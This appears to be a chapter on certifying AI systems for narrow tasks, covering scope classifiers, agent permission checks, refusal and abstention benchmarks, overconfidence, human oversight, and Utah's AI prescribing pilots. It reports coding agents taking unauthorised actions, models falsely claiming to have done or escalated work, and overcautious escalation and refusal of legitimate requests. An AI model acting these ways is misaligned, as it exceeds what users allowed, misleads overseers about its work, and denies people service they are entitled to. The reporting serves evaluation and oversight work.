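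Both boundaries depend on measurements that are much easier than the task itself. A sensor can detect rain without being able to drive, and software can detect a blurred photograph without being able to find disease in it. Open-ended conversation offers few such measurements. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persona Guardrail* how Uber keeps its customer-facing assistants to their purpose. They point out that nobody can list every allowed and forbidden request, because people can phrase them in endless ways.

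Deciding whether a message is within scope can also take as much understanding as answering it. A customer who asks the insurer to take her husband off the policy may want a routine change, or she may be divorcing him while he owns half the house. A conversation can move out of scope after the system has accepted it, unlike the eye test, which has all its photographs before it gives a result.

### A classifier in front of the system

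Deployers of conversational systems therefore often use a second model to sort incoming messages. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a simple version at the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, where a quick call to a language model lets through questions about submitting structures and turns away sales pitches and job applications. Those messages are easy to tell apart, but the cases a certifier excludes usually look much more like the approved ones.

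Uber's classifier compares each request and reply with two written descriptions, one of what the assistant is for and one of what it must refuse. Its designers found that a list of permitted requests alone tends to block too many legitimate ones, because no such list is complete. They draft the list from the assistant's code and product documents, then run the classifier on live traffic without blocking anything and add the legitimate requests that the list missed. On their benchmark, the classifier detected 93.5% of out-of-scope messages, compared with 57.3% for a general-purpose language model used as the guard. But it doesn't check what the assistant does between the request and the reply, so a forbidden action could go undetected if the reply is acceptable.

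Classifiers that check an AI system's actions have done badly, mainly because nobody had told them which actions the user had authorised. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied three coding agents on routine jobs such as deleting old files. Each agent had a separate AI classifier that approved or blocked its actions. The classifiers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

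Stronger checking models didn't solve the problem. For two of the agents, the stronger model approved slightly more of the unauthorised actions. For the third, it approved far fewer, but only because it refused to decide the cases that needed a closer look, and the software treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked many more legitimate actions for the same reason.

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a statement of what the agent could touch, such as only a certain person's files in a certain area. On the same recorded actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents themselves had the statement from the start, they attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

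An insurer shouldn't expect results that good, because the researchers derived their statements from the benchmark's own answers, and a real specification will have gaps. Still, a deployer whose classifier lets too much through should probably check the task specification before paying for a better model.

The certifier also has to measure how often the classifier rejects approved cases and how often it lets excluded ones through. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) recommends setting the threshold on representative approved traffic and then monitoring errors, partly because a classifier may wrongly reject some groups of users more than others. Approved traffic can't show how many excluded cases get through, so the certifier also needs a supply of excluded cases. By the 3/n rule, catching 30 out of 30 disputed valuations would show that fewer than 10% get through.

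Using a rule and a classifier together helps only if they miss different cases. If each catches 80% of disputed valuations and their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If they miss the same cases, such as customers who complain politely and never mention a dispute, as many as 20% get past both.

### Whether the system refuses

The deployer can also tell the system what it may not do and rely on it to refuse. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the instructions for 21 specialised assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. It asked each assistant questions it was meant to answer and exam questions from unrelated fields, some of them reworded to sound like the assistant's normal business.

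| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Answering one off-topic question could make a model more likely to answer others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused nearly all plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one in the same conversation. Adding a reminder of the original instructions to each message helped several models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse many legitimate questions. With the reminder, that model refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but accepted only 57% of legitimate ones, down from 97%.

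Newer models probably refuse more reliably when a request is clearly unrelated to their role, such as a university exam question sent to a bank's help desk. But an insurer's system may not refuse a disputed valuation, because such claims are ordinary business for an insurer. The only reason to turn them away is that the system handles them badly, and it may not detect that.

The system should also stop when a case lacks information it needs. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that were missing an essential fact. Models sometimes identified what was missing and answered anyway. After some training on such questions, one Qwen model identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. Models trained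 to decide whether a question was answerable before starting to solve it almost always declined once they had identified missing information.

More capable models don't necessarily decline more often when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, and found that larger models were no better at declining. Training models to reason at length made them worse at declining, even though they got more of the answerable questions right.

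A system may also say it is escalating a claim without doing so. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four downloadable models on requests they had no tools to carry out. In 45.9% of responses, the models promised to do the work anyway or claimed to have done it. The rate was 12% on requests from a customer-support dataset, so the high average comes largely from harder requests that the researchers wrote from templates. An insurer should still count a claim as escalated only when it appears in a handler's queue.

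### Whether models know when they will fail

Some excluded cases look so ordinary that the system could catch them only by predicting its own failure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the cases where it gives itself an 80% chance. A badly calibrated model can still be useful if it is less confident about the cases it gets wrong, because a certifier can use test results to correct confidence that is consistently too high. If the model is equally confident about its successes and failures, no correction will separate them.

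Agents have done poorly both at estimating how often they succeed and at telling which of their solutions are correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each model how likely its solutions were to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The estimates were also little better than guessing at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

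The models ranked tasks slightly better before any work had started. The differences could be chance, or a finished solution that looks plausible may reassure a model that would otherwise have doubted it. Telling the models to look for bugs made them less overconfident. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions alike, while the other two seemed to lower theirs more for bad ones.

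On shorter coding tasks, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model was overconfident, but that most could tell better than chance which tasks they would fail. The researchers then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, half of them for tasks the model couldn't do. Some models, including Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, turned down more contracts after a few failures and made more money, mostly because they had become more cautious. They had become only slightly better at telling the good contracts from the bad.

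Overconfidence persisted into autumn 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and one small Qwen model overestimated its chances by 38 to 41 points.

Training can help a model predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding a small model for confidence that matched its results taught it to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, though not which individual attempts. Per-task certification mainly requires knowing which tasks the model will fail. But the clear results came from simulated worlds described in text, and a test on online shopping was inconclusive. Until a test on the deployer's own cases shows otherwise, a certifier should assume that a model's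 confidence does not predict its failures.

### Accepting some cases and passing on the rest

A deployer that can estimate each case's risk, using the model or a separate predictor, can let the system handle the safer cases and give the rest to people. This is called selective prediction. The share of cases the system handles is its coverage, and its failure rate on those cases is its selective risk. A stricter risk threshold lowers coverage and, if the estimates are informative, also lowers selective risk.

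Suppose the insurer's system fails on 5% of all claims. The table compares risk scores with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.58, assuming that the scores follow normal distributions. ADeLe's predictor averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, and GPT-5.2 Codex achieved 0.58 when it judged its finished work.

| Claims the system accepts | Failure rate among them, AUROC 0.84 | Failure rate among them, AUROC 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
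| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

With the better scores, the insurer can meet a 0.5% failure limit only by giving 70% of claims to people. Giving people the same share with the worse scores would still leave a failure rate seven times the limit.

Two systems that are almost equally accurate can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases with one system and 29.6% with the other.

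A threshold that did well in a test may have done so by luck. Conformal risk control chooses one with a statistical guarantee. The certifier takes a set of cases with known answers, starts with a very strict threshold, and calculates the usual upper bound on the failure rate among the accepted cases. It then loosens the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds the limit, and uses the last threshold that passed. If the certifier calculates each bound at 95% confidence, there is at most a 5% chance that the chosen threshold has a true failure rate above the limit.

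The test set has to be large, because only accepted cases count towards the 600 clean ones that a 0.5% limit requires. If the threshold accepts 30% of claims, the certifier needs at least 2,000 claims with known answers.

Some refusals are unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a system with an overall failure rate of μ and a limit of α must refuse at least this share of cases, however good its risk scores are:

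(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the insurer, this minimum is (0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005), or about 4.5%. Even using the better scores in the table meant refusing 70% of claims, so nearly all of the extra work comes from not knowing which claims will fail. On Kotte's own datasets, with a 10% limit, the minimum ranged from 0% for extracting structured data to 78% for one set of factual questions.

Like any test result, the guarantee holds only for cases from the same source and in the same mix as the test cases. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, where the system's overall failure rate was above the limit, failures exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 trials. A monitor that received the right answer to every case avoided this by certifying none of the 16, but few deployers have all those answers.

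A guarantee across all cases can also hide poor results on one kind of case. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that when the mix of questions shifted, errors under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group of questions eliminated the violations for two models on one benchmark, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. For the same reason, each task should have its own threshold under per-task certification, though some tasks will have too few cases to set one.

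The guarantee also can't cover a feature that none of the test cases had. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can give identical results on all the data used to certify them and still differ greatly once such a feature appears. The paper proposes a monitor that detects when incoming data has moved outside the conditions in which the model is reliable, much as a vehicle detects that it is leaving its operational design domain. Declining to answer outside those conditions cut errors by 28%.

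### People who check the answers

Deployers often count on a human supervisor to catch whatever the other checks miss. But in the jagged frontier experiment, consultants tended to follow GPT-4 to the wrong conclusion, and medical trials show how strong that tendency can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

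| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% for physicians given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

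People supervising AI agents also miss many errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) found that in three X-ray experiments run by teams of AI agents and a person, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. The agents caught many of their own errors, but some of the person's catches were valuable. In one case, the person noticed that measurements were on a coarser grid than the settings specified, which led an agent to find and fix the faulty code.

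Other studies are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists usually spotted these hallucinations, and those working with the model made fewer errors overall. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

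The difference probably depends on what the reviewer can compare the output with. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats supervision as a signal-detection task, in which a person must notice a cue, interpret it and decide whether to step in. A doctor who has just talked to the patient will notice if the note gets the dose wrong. The cardiologists could check the model's claims against the test reports. A radiologist with a borderline mammogram has only the same ambiguous image the AI had.

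*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the insurer's handlers are more likely to notice a wrong total on a settlement than a missing question about when the stain first appeared.

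Adding a person can make the results worse. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. If the system is clearly better than the staff at a task, a supervisor who can overrule it may do more harm than good.

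*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to improve detection. Supervisors can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Employers can keep workloads low enough for supervisors to think, and audit a sample of the cases where the supervisor agreed with the AI. If a claims handler values every claim independently, the AI saves the insurer hardly any time, so it makes sense to require independent valuations only for a random sample and for the claims with the highest risk scores.

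Supervisors also need to know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of tests designed to expose a fault. The certifier's test results can help supervisors decide what to check. If the system tended to mistake old stains for new damage, for example, handlers can check the age of every stain.

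The certifier can measure how many errors supervisors catch by planting some in their normal work. If the system fails on 2% of claims and handlers catch 26% of the errors, as the person did in the best of the X-ray experiments, about 1.5% of claims will still be wrong after review. To bring that down to 0.5%, handlers would have to catch 75% of the errors, even on busy days when the system has been right fifty times in a row.

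## Granting independence in stages in Utah's prescribing pilots

An AI system saves its deployer little time if a person checks every case, so the deployer has to reduce the checks at some point for the system to be worth using. Utah has been trying this with prescription renewals since January 2026. An AI system from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a prescription. Physicians check all its renewals at first, and the state can let the company reduce the checks in stages.

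Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic Final Agreement*, 2026). The division promised not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic kept to the terms. The contract works as a certificate for a single task, though the state stresses that it doesn't endorse the product.

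### One task and 192 medicines

The system is allowed to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new medicine or change a treatment. Patients first prove their identity and send a photograph of the label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a renewal fits the clinical guidelines, the system sends it to the pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI.

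A list of 192 medicines sets the outer limit. It runs from vitamin C and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives, blood pressure tablets and blood thinners, and it leaves out all controlled substances. The system has to pass a case to a physician in any of these situations:

- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The information conflicts, or the case falls outside the guidelines.
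- The case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow.
- The patient may have a complication from the medicine.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

This is a sensible task to start with because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment. That puts the work on the safer side of the line Leng drew for physician associates. But the contract doesn't define the complexity thresholds, so nobody could use it to test whether the system escalates the right cases.

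Doctronic's evidence also came from different work than renewing prescriptions. Its application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-authored by two of its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent-care patients have a new problem, whereas someone renewing a blood pressure tablet may feel fine while their kidneys are failing. The study provides little evidence of whether the system would notice.

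### Three phases and no pass mark

The signed contract reduces the checks as follows:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

The phases resemble ten Cate's levels of trust for trainees, except that they are tied to numbers of patients rather than to a supervisor's judgment that the trainee is ready. Doctronic has to measure how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later it also has to measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and then patient satisfaction and speed. The contract sets no pass mark for any of these measures, and some of them don't measure safety, since a system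 that approved every renewal request would have a perfect approval rate.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical tool must ordinarily reach a numeric agreement rate before it advances, and Doctronic can't enter phase two without the office's approval. But without a published number, neither a patient nor the company can tell in advance whether, say, 91% agreement is enough. The state could also choose a number after seeing the results, which a pass mark is supposed to prevent.

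### What 250 patients can show

Even if a phase one with no failures puts the overall failure rate below about 1.2%, it would provide almost no evidence about any single medicine. The 250 patients average 1.3 per medicine on the list. A medicine that makes up 1% of renewals would probably appear two or three times, with an 8% chance of not appearing at all. Three correct renewals are compatible with a 63% failure rate for that medicine.

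The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, described physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals "of each drug class". The signed contract set the number at 250 patients in total, but the state has since moved closer to Dinsmore's description. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within that group.

The change makes phase one much more informative. The contract's list sorts the medicines into nine classes, and if those are the groups, physicians will check about 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance. But a class could still advance even if the AI handles one of its medicines badly. The class for preventing blood clots has only five medicines, so each might get around 50 reviews. The cardiovascular class started with more than 40, so each would get far fewer. One was flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.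 If the state hadn't removed it, it could have advanced mainly because the AI did well on a few hundred prescriptions for cholesterol and blood pressure medicines.

One patient can also account for several prescriptions. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come straight back for a second or third renewal. If the system misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on each renewal, so 250 prescriptions provide less independent evidence than 250 patients would.

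Phase two is the strongest part of the design. A further 1,000 clean cases would lower the overall bound to about 0.24%, and physicians would see how the system performs when nobody approves its decisions first. (Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the contract requires review of every decision.) The drawback is that a patient may already be taking the wrong medicine by the time a physician reviews the decision.

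The monthly samples in phase three are too small to catch rare errors quickly. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and five of them are wrong. Physicians who review 5% of the renewals have a 23% chance of seeing at least one error, and those who review 10% have a 41% chance. They would do better to review most blood thinner renewals and very few vitamin renewals, but the contract doesn't require this.

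### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026, when every renewal still needed a physician's approval. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the same main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. After the second review, 97% of the recommendations had approval from at least one physician. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

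For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, and a physician thought this was right | 19 |
| AI escalated, and a physician thought this was overcautious | 9 |

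The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Suppose physicians queried 9% of cases at random, regardless of what the AI decided. Sending only those cases to a second physician would raise agreement from 91% to 99%, while requiring both physicians to approve every case would lower it to 83%.

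The state told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging because it suggests that many of the disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion, and no system can be expected to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other. But equal rates of disagreement can involve very different amounts of harm. Two doctors may differ over whether a blood test is recent enough, while the AI and a doctor may differ because the AI missed a dangerous drug interaction.

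A more basic limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new painkiller, the physician wouldn't know about it either, and both would approve a bad renewal. Physicians also tend to follow a recommendation they can see, as the radiologists did with mammograms, and these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. An evaluator could check for these problems by having independent physicians interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's conclusion, then comparing their decisions with the AI's.

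The other evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the contract schedules most of those measurements for later.

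The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But out of every 100 requests, the system escalated 19 correctly and nine out of overcaution, and a looser threshold will probably let some of the 19 through as well. The tuned system would also be a different configuration from the one the physicians had reviewed.

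### The medical board's objections

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. The state answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their changes. The state also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board seems to have since gained the consultation it wanted. It now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, which says that outside evaluators will also vet new ones.

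The board's letter also alluded to financial motives. The state replied that neither it nor the department had any interest in a company's finances. That doesn't settle whether Doctronic's own incentives are a problem. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but each escalated case takes a physician's time, and early on Doctronic charged patients only $4 for a renewal.

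The clinical objection is more serious. The board argued that every renewal is a new decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. It said a patient who keeps renewing without assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years. The consumer group Public Citizen made the same case in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). The state pointed out in reply that the AI has to ask about all of these things, and that patients must still see a clinician regularly.

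Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) covered the problem in much more depth. It acknowledged that a dispensing record lacks much of what a patient's full medical record may contain, such as kidney tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses, and that this matters most in long-term illness, the area in which Doctronic works.

But the office was reluctant to hold the AI to a stricter standard than existing services. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record could shut out the people the service might help most. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a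 free remote appointment, and note why any patients decline.

That comparison is fair, up to a point. The office itself notes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and the AI can do neither. The memorandum is also inconsistent about the risk. It partly justifies the softer rule by saying that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, then proposes these extra conditions for drugs on the list:

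| Medicine | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding before each refill, with any yes going to a physician; current laboratory values on file; a physician visit at about day 90, then twice a year |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | A physician visit at day 60, then every quarter |
| Short courses of steroids | No renewal by the AI alone |
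| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |
| Flecainide | Removal from the list |

These conditions are better than the original list because they treat renewing a blood thinner and renewing an allergy tablet as different tasks. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital.

It is less clear who is responsible for a mistake. In its FAQ, the office assures patients that the licensing standards for the physician behind each prescription are "untouched". Under the contract, however, the licensing division agreed not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who only provides a name for the AI's renewals and never deals with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped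 damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office proposed removing both terms for renewals. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford had called the contract murky on who is responsible, and had warned that companies may change a system after approval with much less scrutiny.

The state's main reason for refusing to suspend the pilot was that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason in phase one, when a suspension would have prevented little harm and stopped the collection of evidence, but it doesn't establish when the physicians can safely step back. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight in the same pilot. The best response would be independent evidence, and the state has begun an outside evaluation of Doctronic's data.

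Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ that month, any continuation would be the office's decision and would not be automatic.

### Stricter terms for psychiatric renewals

Utah's second prescribing agreement, which covers Legion Health, shows that a regulator can write pass marks into a contract. Legion's AI renews maintenance psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two pilots, the AI may not handle antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. It must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

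A physician reviews Legion's first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the required rate of agreement with the AI is above 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after prescriptions are sent, and the required rate rises to above 99%. These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. At those limits, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3.6% in the first stage and 1.6% in the second.

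Clear numerical thresholds are an improvement, but these may be the wrong ones. Doctronic's 91% would fail, as would its more generous 97%. If psychiatrists disagree with each other as often as Doctronic's reviewers did, no system could pass an honest review, and physicians who work for the company would be under pressure to accept doubtful cases. Harmful errors, as judged by outside physicians, would be harder to measure, but a limit on them would be closer to what patients care about.

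### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system prescribe for patients whom no clinician had seen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot. Nolla Health's app looks at photographs of an adult's face, asks structured questions and picks an acne treatment from a set of approved options, all of which are applied to the skin. The state requires the app to block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a condition that makes the medicine unsafe.

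This extends prescribing from diagnosed to undiagnosed patients, though in much the way Leng allowed, for a minor complaint and under a fixed protocol. Mistakes should usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner, but the system still has to recognise when spots on a face aren't acne.

At first, physicians review every prescription before the pharmacy receives it. According to the office's FAQ, two independent Utah physicians must approve each one, though ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one physician. Patients don't need an appointment, as *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) correctly reports, but news reports can give the impression that no doctor is involved.

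After the first stage, physicians no longer check prescriptions before the AI issues them. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a first stage of 100 patients, a second of 500 whose prescriptions physicians review daily after they are issued, and a final stage with weekly reviews of a sample. The FAQ instead lists weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly reviews in the last, covering at least 10% of prescriptions. On either account, most patients in the final stage will get a prescription that no doctor reviews.

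To leave the first stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", the cases that the AI must block or escalate. The separate rule for hard stops is a good idea, but testing it requires enough hard-stop cases. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all ten, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Planted cases would settle this sooner than waiting for real ones. The company says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, which is just above the pass mark.

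A state may not have the power to authorise this at all. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. The office says its pilots do not affect federal authority over devices.

Two more pilots had state approval but hadn't begun by early October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state briefed the medical board. The state also asked the board to help assess options for permanent law.

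For pilots like Nolla's, the office has added a rule that the company must report a severe injury or critical system failure within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed contract has no such rule. It lets the state cancel the whole pilot at any time, but a regulator is more likely to act on an early warning if it can restore full physician review without shutting the service down.

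## Renewing a certificate when the model changes

A certificate covers one configuration and one stream of cases, and neither stays the same for long. The supplier may replace the model, or retire it so that the deployer has to choose another. Someone in the office may edit the instructions or add a tool. The cases may also change, for example because a hard winter brings more burst pipes or customers start using AI to write their letters. Any of these changes can raise the failure rate above the limit stated in the certificate. A certificate can also become too strict, because a model released a few months later may easily handle a task that the certifier excluded.

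### Better averages and new failures

Suppose a new version of the model raises the insurer's accuracy from 95% to 97%. It may have fixed errors on 2% of claims and introduced none, or fixed errors on 4% and introduced new ones on 2%. In the second scenario, the system fails on 3% of claims, and the old version handled two-thirds of those correctly.

New failures are more dangerous than old ones because the office has arranged its work around the old ones. If the old version misread handwriting, the office has a rule that sends handwritten claims to people. A new version that reads handwriting well but confuses typed dates will make its mistakes on typed claims, which nobody is checking.

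Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured such changes on a simple job. Models graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it matched a person's. The researchers kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. The table shows scores averaged across their two test collections, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

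| Change of model | Correct before | Correct after | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | about 22% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | about 7% |

The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right, but the figure is consistent with the scores only if it is a share of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore got nearly half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

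The damage also depended on the instructions. When the models had to work through a list of questions about each passage, the move to GPT-5 Mini broke only 11.5% of grades, and the average score rose. But for the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the same list raised the share of broken grades from 4.8% to 11.5%. A certifier therefore can't rely on someone else's test of an update and has to test the new model with the office's own instructions.

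These are mostly small, cheap models on a task where exact agreement with a person is hard, so an insurer should expect different numbers, but the pattern probably carries over. Even the two clear improvements in the table turned about one grade in every 15 to 18 from right to wrong.

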